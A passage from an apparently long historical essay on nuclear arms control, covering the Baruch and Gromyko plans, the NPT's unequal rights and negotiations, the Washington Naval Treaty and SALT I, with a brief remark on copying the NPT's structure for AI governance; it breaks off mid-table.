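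### Gromyko's plan: ban first, control later

On 19 June, five days after Baruch's speech, Gromyko proposed the opposite order. His draft convention would have banned the production and use of atomic weapons and required states to destroy their existing bombs within three months. Wu counts the three months from the conclusion of the agreement, while Zaidi and Dafoe count them from its entry into force, which would have allowed time for ratification. Either way, the United States would have disarmed long before any system of control was ready.

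Each country would have punished violators under its own laws. Gromyko also proposed two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and the other on how to ensure that states complied. States would therefore still have had to negotiate controls, and the Security Council veto would have remained in force.

Gromyko's plan was about as one-sided as Baruch's, but it favoured Moscow. The United States would have lost its whole stockpile within months. The Soviet Union had no bombs to destroy and could have continued its programme in secret, with no inspectors to find it. Soviet negotiators acknowledged that once the first agreement was in force, there was no guarantee of a second one on control. Truman had told Baruch in July that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. In an October speech, Baruch asked why America alone should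 make sacrifices "by way of unilateral disarmament".

Meanwhile, the Americans continued their own programme. In July 1946, while the Commission was in session, the US Navy and Army exploded two atomic bombs among a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The tests were consistent with Baruch's proposal, which allowed the United States to keep making bombs until control was working, but they showed publicly what that meant in practice. In a newspaper report preserved in Papers Past, Gromyko asks why nations should stockpile atomic weapons if all agreed that atomic energy should be used only for the benefit of mankind. He told a committee of the Commission in July that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts".

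### From the vote to the Soviet bomb

The Commission adopted its first report, which largely followed the American plan, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Many histories date the vote to 31 December 1946, the date on the report, but a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) shows that it took place the day before. According to the cable, Gromyko objected that the veto proposals amounted to a revision of the UN Charter and that the report did not place atomic control within the Security Council system. He also argued that a ban on atomic weapons should be the first step.

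The members did fill one gap in Baruch's proposal by recommending that the Commission itself supervise the transition and decide when one stage had ended and the next could begin. This took the decision away from the United States, at least formally. But the Commission decided by majority, and the United States had just won a vote with ten of the twelve members on its side. If the Soviet government believed the time had come for the Americans to give up their bombs, it would have needed to persuade several of those ten.

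Discussion continued for almost three more years. In 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed twelve amendments to the report. One called for the destruction of finished and unfinished weapons, and the argument over it shows how hard it was to separate the order of steps from the other issues. The American delegate said that the real danger was the nuclear fuel left over when a bomb was taken apart, so the issue was control of that fuel. The Soviet delegate agreed that the fuel should not be destroyed, but would not discuss control apart from the destruction of weapons. The members also could not agree on what "destruction" meant.

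The Soviets also made proposals on inspection. They would accept periodic visits to declared plants but not inspectors permanently stationed in a country, and they offered very little on undeclared plants. They rejected international ownership, which Gromyko called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". According to the United Nations record of a 1948 debate, the Soviet side was still asking for a ban, arguing that after almost two years the Commission could at least have concluded a convention prohibiting atomic weapons. That May the Commission reported that it had reached an impasse, and in the summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have approved the Commission's reports.

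In the autumn of 1948 the Soviet delegation proposed two conventions, one banning atomic weapons and the other establishing control, which governments would sign and bring into force at the same time. This was a real change from the Soviet position of 1946 on the order of steps. But states could destroy their bombs in months and might need years to build a working control system, so if both conventions took effect on the same day, the United States could be disarmed well before the inspectors were ready. The General Assembly endorsed the majority plan instead, by 40 votes to 6 with 4 abstentions, and further talks produced no agreement.

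While the diplomats argued, the American stockpile grew from about nine bombs in 1946 to more than 100 in 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe put it at fewer than 20 in 1947, so most of the growth came after the first report had failed. The Soviet programme's first experimental reactor began operating in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the Commission voted.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. A letter from the Atomic Energy Commission was on the UN Security Council's agenda on 16 September, according to the *Security Council Official Records* (1949). Truman announced the Soviet test on 23 September, which some accounts, including Wu's, give as the date of the explosion. The General Assembly suspended the Commission's work that November.

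### Would another order have worked?

The Soviet Union had sufficient reason to refuse Baruch's order of steps, whatever else Stalin wanted. It would have had to reveal its resources and give up control of its uranium while the United States went on making bombs, in return for disarmament that had no date and that Washington had not firmly promised. Even a Soviet government with no particular desire for atomic weapons might have thought this too risky. Bernhard Bechhoefer, who worked on early arms control negotiations at the State Department, called the timing of the bombs' elimination perhaps the most fundamental difference between the two sides. Wu thinks Soviet doubts about the American pledge helped keep Moscow attached to its own proposals.

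A better order might not have produced an agreement. The closest test is the Soviet change of position in 1948. The two sides were then closer on the order than in 1946, but they remained far apart on what control should involve. The Soviets still refused international ownership and the kind of inspection that might find a secret plant, and rearranging the steps would not have dealt with either objection. This is a poor test, though, because the Soviet Union was by then less than a year from its first bomb and had blockaded West Berlin, so it may have made the offer mainly for effect. Western governments also did little to find out whether the offer could lead to an agreement.

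Others put more of the blame on the veto clause. OSTI's *international control*, a history by the US Department of Energy, describes the Soviet Union as unwilling to surrender its veto, but notes that it justified its abstention by saying the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Bechhoefer argued that Baruch's insistence on the clause let the Soviets oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because it made the dispute about the Charter rather than inspection. There is some evidence that the Soviets were willing to compromise. One of their amendments in 1947 would have let the control body decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". Bechhoefer thought this was worth exploring, but the Americans did not pursue it. Even with majority votes on the daily running of inspections, the Soviet Union could still have blocked punishment in the Security Council, and the disagreement over ownership would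 have remained. The clause probably made the talks more bitter and gave Gromyko an easy argument, but it seems unlikely that removing it would have been enough to secure agreement.

A different explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb and would have turned down any plan that kept him from getting one. His government set up a special committee to build one in August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima and well before Baruch proposed his stages. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway discusses documents from Stalin's files, which show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the United Nations talks carefully. But according to the summary in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the two men did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

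This evidence supports the view that Stalin would have refused in any case, but it doesn't settle the matter. Most of the documents concern the last three months of 1946, after the Bikini tests and several months of public quarrelling, when both governments had already taken up their positions. They show what Stalin and Molotov thought of Baruch's offer at that point, but not how they would have responded in June to an American offer to stop making bombs by a fixed date. Even if Stalin doubted that an agreement was possible, he may still have wanted one, and Baruch's terms gave him good reason to doubt.

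Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure had several causes, and that removing one would probably not have changed the outcome. They point to the two powers' conflicting interests around the world, their different expectations of an agreement, and a mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. In their account, the Truman administration had given up whatever hope it had by mid-1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, and hoped to learn about the American programme. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that they had far less historical work to draw on for the Soviet side than for the American.

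Their conclusion is the most convincing of these explanations, partly because it accounts for American behaviour as well as Soviet. Washington's willingness to offer a different order is as doubtful as Stalin's willingness to accept one, which is the more usual question. Hancock would not compromise on the basic principles, Vandenberg and Connally wanted security at every stage, and Truman would not give up the bomb before control was certain. Washington's minimum demand was a working control system before it disarmed, and until at least 1948 Moscow's was the destruction of the American bombs before that system existed, so no order of steps could have satisfied both.

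The order of the steps still mattered, because it was one of the few causes of Moscow's refusal that the Americans could have changed on their own. They could not remove Stalin's suspicion or open up Soviet society, but they could have named a date for ending bomb production, or paused it during the talks while keeping the bombs they had. A pause would have preserved the American monopoly and done little military harm as long as the Soviet Union had no bomb. It would also have given Moscow some evidence that the United States was willing to limit itself. Truman never made such an offer, so we don't know whether Stalin would have responded to one.

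## How the Non-Proliferation Treaty won acceptance for unequal rights

Britain, France and China tested nuclear weapons in the twenty years after the Baruch Plan. By the mid-1960s American intelligence was warning that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want them, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), a collection of declassified documents. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had never settled the order of steps for giving up their own bombs, agreed to keep other countries from getting them. The resulting treaty, the NPT, opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in 1970. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026) counts 191 members, almost every country in the world, and all but five of them have given up the right to have nuclear weapons.

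### Two classes of state, article by article

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. A state that tested later can join only as a non-nuclear member, which means giving up its weapons. Changing the date would take an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so any of the five can prevent other states from gaining that status.

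Articles I to III give the two classes different duties. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear state make them, but they may keep building, testing and deploying their own. The non-nuclear states promise not to make nuclear weapons, accept them from others or seek help in making them. They also accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, on all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes. The treaty requires no safeguards on the nuclear-weapon states. All members must require safeguards when they sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear state.

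Articles IV and V offer non-nuclear members compensation for their unequal rights. Article IV gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. Article V promises non-nuclear members the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions at a price that excludes research costs. Some engineers at the time hoped to use such explosions for large construction projects, but Washington later gave up on the idea, and non-nuclear members gained nothing from the promise.

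Article VI is the only operative article that points towards an end to the division. Each member undertakes "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The duty falls on all members, not just the five. The article sets no date for disarmament, lists no specific measures, and appoints nobody to judge whether the negotiations are in good faith.

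Article X allows a member to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The member must explain its reasons to the other members and the Security Council, but the decision is its own. The article also set the treaty to run for 25 years, after which a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

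### What the non-nuclear states asked for

A once-secret American history of the talks, released in full by the U.S. Department of State (2018), shows how much of this the non-nuclear states had tried to change. The talks took place mainly in the Eighteen Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired. The committee had five members from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from non-aligned countries, but France did not take part because President Charles de Gaulle considered it a propaganda exercise.

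In 1965 the eight non-aligned members issued a joint memorandum listing five principles for a balanced and non-discriminatory treaty, according to *NPT@50*, from IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi. One principle called for an acceptable balance of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. The General Assembly adopted the principles that November. A note to the *U.N. General Assembly Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1966) records 93 votes in favour, none against and 5 abstentions.

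The identical drafts that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted on 24 August 1967 had little balance of this kind. They mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, and they left the safeguards article blank because the two governments could not agree on how the IAEA would inspect West Germany and its neighbours, which already had their own inspection system. Over the next seven months, other governments asked for much more.

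| Request | Asked for by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A separate article on disarmament | Mexico | Accepted |
| Specific disarmament measures in that article | Brazil, India, Romania | Refused |
| Safeguards on the nuclear-weapon states too | Spain | Refused, though the United States and Britain offered to accept some voluntarily |
| A promise in the treaty not to use nuclear weapons against members without them | Romania | Refused |
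| A right to make peaceful nuclear explosives | Brazil | Refused, with Article V as a substitute |
| A limited term | Italy, West Germany | 25 years, where Washington had wanted no limit |
| Further review conferences if a majority asks | Sweden | Accepted |
| A commitment to seek a complete test ban | Sweden | Accepted, in the preamble only |

The non-nuclear states won more on procedure than on limits to the superpowers' arsenals. Sweden proposed the final wording of Article VI in February 1968. Washington was gratified by the "moderation and reasonableness" of the Swedish proposals and told its delegation to support them, but to be cautious when discussing the prospects for a complete test ban, which was losing support there. Both superpowers could accept a duty to negotiate because it left them free to decide what to negotiate and when.

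Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed instead that non-nuclear states renounce nuclear weapons, with the renunciation lapsing if the nuclear powers failed to make progress on disarmament and on protection against nuclear attack. This would have made the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states conditional rather than permanent, and given the non-nuclear states leverage. Adrian Fisher, a senior American negotiator, saw the proposal as a competitor to the treaty and thought Italy might be looking for a way to drop the treaty.

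A state that gives up the bomb might reasonably ask that nobody use one against it, but the superpowers could not agree on how to promise this. The American draft covered any non-nuclear member of the treaty that was not taking part in an attack assisted by a nuclear power. The Soviet version excluded countries with foreign nuclear weapons on their soil. Yuli Vorontsov, a Soviet diplomat, explained that his country's military would accept nothing that stopped it from threatening West Germany while American weapons were there. The two sides dropped the promise and joined Britain in proposing a Security Council resolution that welcomed their intention to help victims of nuclear aggression. Each of the three could veto any Council action to provide that help. The Swedish representative remarked that so much effort had produced very little.

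The superpowers were also in a hurry. A conference of non-nuclear states was due to meet in August 1968, and American officials feared it would produce unacceptable demands, so they set out to win a vote in the General Assembly first. According to the National Security Archive, the plan was to isolate states close to having a bomb, such as India, from the large majority that had no prospect of one. The plan worked, and on 12 June the Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4. A list published by the IAEA shows 21 abstentions, including France, India, Brazil and Argentina.

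### Why most states signed

Most of the states that voted for the treaty had neither a plan to build a bomb nor the means to build one. Senegal and Bolivia, which ratified quickly, gave up a legal right they had no use for. Such states make up much of the treaty's membership, so its total of 191 members overstates how much governments have sacrificed.

Even so, a country without a nuclear programme could benefit from joining if it got civilian technology in return. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, counts Mexico among the early members that gained access to American fuel for research reactors by signing. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, could also put pressure on states that stayed out. The treaty let members sell to outsiders under safeguards that covered only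 the plant in question, but the two governments came to demand inspection of a buyer's whole programme whether or not it had joined, so staying out did not free a buyer from inspection.

Sweden had more to give up. Its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States in 1963 that Sweden could develop its own weapons quickly and easily. He said it had no desire to, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. A treaty that West Germany also joined removed much of Sweden's reason to build a bomb. Countries in this position cared mainly about inequality with their neighbours, and the treaty put them and their neighbours under the same rules. Erlander also hoped that a great-power agreement would spare his government from facing the issue at all.

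West Germany relied on the American alliance and wanted to be sure the treaty would leave it intact. American weapons were stored on West German territory for German forces to use in a war, and West Germany had a seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. William Foster, the head of the American arms control agency, assured the German ambassador that the treaty permitted whatever it did not prohibit. The United States even supported the view that a future European union could inherit the British and French arsenals. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger disliked the treaty's inflexibility but thought that a good ally should not stand in its way. His finance minister, Franz-Josef Strauss, strongly opposed it. West Germany did not sign until 1969, after Willy Brandt became chancellor.

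Japan, which also had an American guarantee, took about as long. VCDNP's *NPT Briefing Book 2019 Section Three* (2020) records that early efforts to win ratifications focused on these two countries, and that both were members by 1977. An American guarantee did not make acceptance automatic. Australia was also an ally, but its prime minister, John Gorton, told Secretary of State Dean Rusk in April 1968 that he was not sure Australia could rely on the United States against nuclear blackmail. He did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years. Australia ratified in 1973, after a change of government.

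The Australian talks also show how much a non-nuclear member could keep. Gorton's officials wanted to know how far they could go towards a bomb under the treaty, so that Australia would not be behind India or Japan if either suddenly withdrew. The Americans replied that enriching uranium, stockpiling nuclear material and doing research on plutonium metal were allowed under safeguards, but building a prototype bomb was not. About this time a State Department analyst warned that a country could reach "nuclear pregnancy" legally, withdraw, and then build weapons fast. This was a weakness in the treaty, but it also made the treaty easier to accept. A country that could resume work close to where it had stopped was risking much less than the Soviet Union would have by handing its uranium to an international authority.

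South Korea joined in 1975 and then announced that it would buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a bomb. The deal collapsed after the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor it was helping to build, and promised to keep its troops in South Korea. Washington put similar pressure on Taiwan. The Soviet Union had comparable influence in Eastern Europe, but it failed to persuade Romania to support the draft treaty at a Warsaw Pact meeting in March 1968.

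Verdier explains this mixture of methods with a model of two neighbours in a local arms race. Let z measure the intensity of their rivalry and c the cost of building a bomb. A state that arms alone gains z − c, and a state that alone refrains loses z. If both arm, each loses c. The superpowers offer a reward a for joining and threaten a punishment d for staying out. A state that keeps its word if it joins will do so when

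a + d ≥ z − c.

If a bomb costs 2, a state whose rivalry makes the bomb worth 3 will join the treaty for rewards and avoided punishments worth 1, while a state whose rivalry makes it worth 10 needs 8. Offering every state 8 would be wasteful, so in Verdier's account the superpowers put modest inducements in the treaty itself, made separate deals with states that needed more, and excluded and punished those that would have needed too much.

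The model fits the broad pattern, but its condition for joining is the same whether or not the neighbour joins, because a state whose neighbour has disarmed also has more to gain from being the only one armed. Erlander's remarks and Pakistan's behaviour suggest that real governments cared a great deal about what their neighbours did.

### Who refused

In late 1967, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, told Canadian diplomats that with China and Pakistan nearby, she saw no choice but to keep the option of producing nuclear weapons. When Canada warned that its parliament would probably demand a review of aid to India if she refused to sign the treaty, she said she had already considered that.

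India also objected to the treaty as discriminatory, but it is hard to know how much this objection mattered by itself. The best evidence comes from Vikram Sarabhai, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, who opposed an Indian explosives programme. In April 1968 he told an American official that his conditions for supporting the treaty included a complete freeze on the existing powers' nuclear forces, stronger guarantees against nuclear threats, and the same rule on peaceful explosives for everyone. Sarabhai may well have meant this, but Gandhi probably would not have signed on those terms unless China, which was not at the talks, had frozen its forces too. In 1974, too late for the treaty's 1967 cut-off, India tested a device that it described as peaceful.

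The American ambassador learned from Japanese colleagues that Pakistan would not sign the treaty unless India did. Israel voted for it in the General Assembly but never signed. A 1966 American planning paper assumed that Washington had enough leverage to contain Israel's nuclear ambitions. When that proved wrong, the United States pressed Israel, and later Pakistan and South Africa, to keep their capability hidden and not to test, according to research discussed in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*. Washington had more to lose by confronting these three countries than by confronting South Korea, and it accepted less from them.

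Brazil complained that the treaty required sacrifices only from non-nuclear states and called it an affront to its sovereignty. American officials were fairly relaxed about the objection. Fisher advised Rusk to tell the Brazilians that they did not have to sign, as long as they did not obstruct the treaty. Brazil and Argentina stayed out until the 1990s.

France and China refused to sign, although the treaty would have given both the privileges of nuclear-weapon states. French ministers called it a sham that would neither stop the spread of weapons nor bring disarmament. But *The Question of the Non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968), a French Ministry of Foreign Affairs memorandum for French embassies, lists the German question and the way the treaty would internationalise West Germany's non-nuclear status first among the influences on French policy. French officials had privately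 told the Soviet Union that they would encourage West Germany to sign. China denounced the treaty as American-Soviet collusion against China. France and China both joined in 1992 as nuclear-weapon states, so they did not have to give up any of their weapons.

### The main rival kept its bombs

In negotiating the 1968 treaty, the United States did not ask the Soviet Union to give up any weapons, slow its programme or admit inspectors, whereas in 1946 it had demanded that Moscow stop before it had built a bomb. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and became one of the three governments that hold its official copies. It promised not to give nuclear weapons to its allies, but it had little wish to do so after its quarrel with China.

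Moscow also gained from the treaty. American officials believed that Moscow had first wanted it as another layer of control over West Germany, and that China's weapons programme and the Middle East war of 1967 had since given the Soviets a broader interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. The United States, though ahead in nuclear weapons, made a concession to get its rival's help in restraining third countries. It had planned a jointly run NATO nuclear fleet, the Multilateral Force, to give West Germany a part in nuclear decisions. The Soviet Union objected, as did most European governments, and treaty talks could progress only after Washington dropped the plan.

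The treaty came closest to a one-sided halt between rivals in the case of China and India. China had tested a bomb and India had not, so the treaty would have stopped India for good while China carried on, and India refused. West Germany and Japan also faced a nuclear-armed adversary but accepted, and each had American protection in place of its own bomb. Sweden, a neutral country close to the Soviet Union, is a partial exception. In making its decision, it came to give more weight to a possible German bomb than to the existing Soviet one.

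This makes the NPT a weak precedent for asking a chief competitor to stop. The treaty shows that many states will accept a permanently lower status if they have protection, weak ambitions or equally restrained neighbours, but it offers no example of the leader's main rival doing so. That matters for proposals to copy its structure for AI, because China could be among the states asked to accept the lower status.

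### From a fixed term to a permanent one

Membership rose slowly at first, from 97 states at the end of 1975 to 141 at the end of 1990. The complaint about Article VI began early. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the 1980 review conference ended without a final declaration because non-aligned members and the nuclear-weapon states could not agree on disarmament.

The 25-year term gave the non-nuclear members one strong bargaining position. In 1995 they could have extended the treaty for a fixed period and made the next renewal depend on progress towards disarmament, but on 11 May they extended it indefinitely in return for political commitments. One decision strengthened the review process, and another set goals for disarmament, including a complete test ban by 1996. A separate resolution called for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons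 of mass destruction. A month earlier, the five nuclear-weapon states had also stated, most of them with exceptions, that they would not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members.

None of these commitments was a legal condition of the extension, so the treaty continued whether or not the nuclear-weapon states kept them. A test ban treaty opened for signature in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999. The Middle East still has no such zone. In effect, the non-nuclear members gave up their only leverage before they had received what they wanted in return.

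They may have had less choice than the rules suggest. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, in *A subtle call to greatness*, argue that the end of the Cold War greatly strengthened American non-proliferation policy. While there were two superpowers, states that refused to cooperate had opportunities to evade pressure from them, but by 1995 only one superpower remained.

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the treaty. It joined in 1985 and gave notice of withdrawal in 1993, but suspended the notice just before it took effect. It froze its plutonium programme for some years from 1994, declared in January 2003 that it had left the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006. North Korea followed the route the State Department analyst had warned about in 1968, except that it had also broken its obligations while still a member.

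States frustrated with Article VI wrote a different treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for all its members alike. In 2017, 122 governments voted to adopt it, and it took effect in 2021. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, so the treaty does not bind the states its supporters were protesting against. NATO governments have also stayed out, because the treaty would forbid them to rely on an American nuclear guarantee. doc.surf's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, puts the five recognised nuclear states' combined stockpile at 13,400 warheads. That is far below the Cold War peak, but Washington and Moscow made most of the cuts through agreements with each other and on their own initiative.

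The latest review conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without agreement, the third in a row to do so. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) describes the proposed document as very modest. It would have reaffirmed support for the treaty and for decisions made at earlier conferences. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, went through four drafts.

The immediate obstacle was Iran rather than disarmament. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that members could not agree on a paragraph declaring that Iran had failed to meet its obligations and could never acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) says that the United States insisted on the references to Iran's programme, and also criticises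 all five nuclear-weapon states for refusing to compromise. "Never" arguably goes further than the treaty, which lets any member leave on three months' notice. Viet then asked for agreement only on improving the review process, but Russia, China and Iran blocked it.

### An unpaid bargain or a rule of the strong?

Many non-nuclear governments see the treaty as a bargain in which they agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament, which the nuclear powers have not kept. Verdier agrees that the United States and the Soviet Union never kept this promise. In 1996 the International Court of Justice strengthened the complaint by advising that states are obliged to negotiate on nuclear disarmament and to bring the negotiations to a conclusion.

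Membership grew even during the arms build-up of the early 1980s, the members made the treaty permanent in 1995, and the one state that left did so to build a bomb. So most governments seem to have joined for benefits other than disarmament, which they did receive, and to have treated the disarmament pledge in Article VI as a hope or a useful argument. The text also gave them little reason to expect more, since they had asked for specific measures and both superpowers had refused.

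The two superpowers could not have coerced more than a hundred countries at once into accepting the treaty, and most did not need to be coerced. There is still good evidence for the alternative view that the treaty is a cartel, in which the states that had the bomb agreed to keep others out. The superpowers wrote the drafts together, rejected unwelcome amendments together and controlled the supply of nuclear fuel.

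*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) combines the two views in a formal model. Some states will always want the bomb, so widespread restraint is possible only if the superpowers collude to force them to comply. The superpowers can manage this only if most other states comply voluntarily, which those states do because they prefer a world with few nuclear states to one with many. Voluntary members in turn have more reason to stay if they expect the superpowers to stop a neighbour from cheating. Data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply support the model's predictions. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the arrangement has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons. Etel Solingen, cited by the National Security Archive, credits it with some successes but thinks leaders' concern for their own political survival may have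 mattered more.

Their explanation of why the superpowers began to collude is more open to question. They point to the trouble that newly nuclear allies, France and China, had caused Washington and Moscow. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, writing in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, thinks this was influential but not decisive. He gives more weight to Soviet fears about Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike the United States, which forced the two to stabilise their relations. American records support his order of events, since officials thought that Moscow had started with Germany and widened its aims later. If Nuti is right, the two countries could cooperate against the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States.

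The combined account explains the record better than either simple view, and it suggests that the division between nuclear and non-nuclear states depends on the strong states continuing to enforce it together. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* argues that competition among the United States, China and Russia is now eroding that cooperation. The 2026 conference is some evidence for this, because Russia and China, two of the five recognized nuclear states, sided with Iran, a non-nuclear member accused of breaking the rules. But they lose very little by blocking a conference document. Their response to an actual Iranian bomb would be a much harder test of their interest in preventing more states from getting nuclear weapons.

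## Unequal limits that strong states accepted

The NPT put no limit on the Soviet arsenal, but in some other agreements strong states accepted worse terms than their competitors. In 1922 Japan agreed to a smaller battle fleet than the United States or Britain, and in 1972 the United States agreed to fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union. In 1987 the Soviet Union promised to scrap about twice as many missiles as the United States, and rich countries agreed to cut ozone-destroying chemicals ten years before poorer ones had to. All four agreements also limited the side with the better terms.

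### Five, five and three: the Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were all building or planning new capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of a fleet. When a conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, surprised the other delegations by proposing that all three countries stop building them at once and scrap a long list of named ships. Hughes wanted to keep the balance of naval power roughly where it stood. He thought if each country argued from its own defence needs, fleets would only grow.

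The treaty text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) allows the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000, a 5:5:3 ratio that also applied to aircraft carriers. All three countries had the same deadlines for disabling their surplus ships (six months after the treaty took effect) and for scrapping them (eighteen months). With a few exceptions, none could start a new capital ship for ten years. The United States, which had the strongest economy and could best afford a race, gave up much of a very large building programme.

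Japan had wanted 70% of the American tonnage rather than 60%. Its naval planners assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be about 1.5 times as strong as the defending fleet. The American fleet would be 1.43 times the size of Japan's at 70%, and 1.67 times at 60%. The US Navy's General Board wanted a ratio of two to one because Japan was much closer to any likely battle.

Japan accepted 60% partly because it expected to do worse without a treaty. According to the historian John Maurer's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest, Japan's naval budget had grown more than fivefold between 1915 and 1921 and was taking almost a third of national spending. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and head of the delegation, knew the country could not keep this up. On 1 December he cabled Tokyo that if the conference failed, the resulting arms race would leave Japan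 with less than the 60% it was objecting to.

Katō also asked for help in justifying the ratio to the Japanese public, and suggested that the United States agree not to increase its fortifications and naval bases in Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records this from minutes of the 1921 talks, which an official read out at a State Department meeting in 1936. Hughes refused to discuss the proposal except as part of a full settlement. Article XIX of the treaty then froze fortifications and bases on many Pacific islands, including Guam, the Philippines, Hong Kong and Formosa, but not Hawaii. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap. In return, the United States completed two more ships and Britain built two.

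The United States gave up little by agreeing to the freeze on bases, because Hughes expected Congress to refuse the money for them anyway. The freeze helped Japan considerably, since an American fleet without a developed base in the western Pacific would have great difficulty fighting there. Japan also benefited from the start. Even if the United States had later broken its word, it would have needed years to build the bases.

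Hughes knew more about Japan's position than Katō realised, because a secret American codebreaking office run by Herbert Yardley was reading the delegation's telegrams. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, on 2 December the office decoded a message in which Tokyo authorised its delegates to accept 5:5:3 if pressed, so Hughes had only to keep pressing.

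Tokyo's message listed several fallback positions. The delegates were to try for 10 to 6.5, then for 10 to 6 with the *Mutsu* and a freeze or reduction of Pacific fortifications. They were to avoid the plain American proposal if they could. Hughes had taken a firm line before the message was decoded. The U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, a telegram from November, told the ambassador to do his utmost to persuade Japan not to insist on a different ratio. The ambassador's reports suggested that the Japanese government would not support Katō if he took an extreme position. The intercepts probably made Hughes more confident in refusing 70%, but he still granted both conditions that Tokyo had attached to 60%.

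The treaty had no inspectors. Members told one another the name, size and building dates of each replacement ship, and otherwise relied on battleships being hard to hide. The treaty took effect in August 1923 and was to run at least until the end of 1936. Any member could end it for all of them by giving two years' notice.

Japan gave notice in December 1934. Saito explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that his government wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system" and had acted alone only because no other power would join it. Secretary of State Hull (1934) replied in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. He distinguished equality of security from equality of armament, arguing that countries with different defensive needs could be equally secure with different numbers of ships.

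Hull had a reasonable case. Maurer thinks the freeze on bases gave Japan naval dominance in the western Pacific despite the ratio. But Japan's naval leaders did not see it that way, and they were gaining influence over politicians who did. Takahashi Korekiyo, who had welcomed the treaty as prime minister and later resisted naval spending as finance minister, was murdered by rebel soldiers in February 1936. Japan's advantage was harder to see than the unequal three-to-five ratio, because recognising it took strategic judgement.

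The compensation, a freeze on fortifications, lapsed with the ratio. In 1936 Britain suggested renewing only the freeze. The American officials at Pell's meeting opposed this because the United States had granted the freeze as part of a general settlement that Japan had since left.

### Higher Soviet ceilings under SALT I

In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), the United States led in technology but accepted lower limits on missile launchers than the Soviet Union. President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Interim Agreement on 26 May 1972. It banned new fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and capped the number of launchers on submarines. The submarine figures below come from the agreement's text, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972). The text gives no totals for land-based launchers, so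 those come from the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, existing or under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Both together | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

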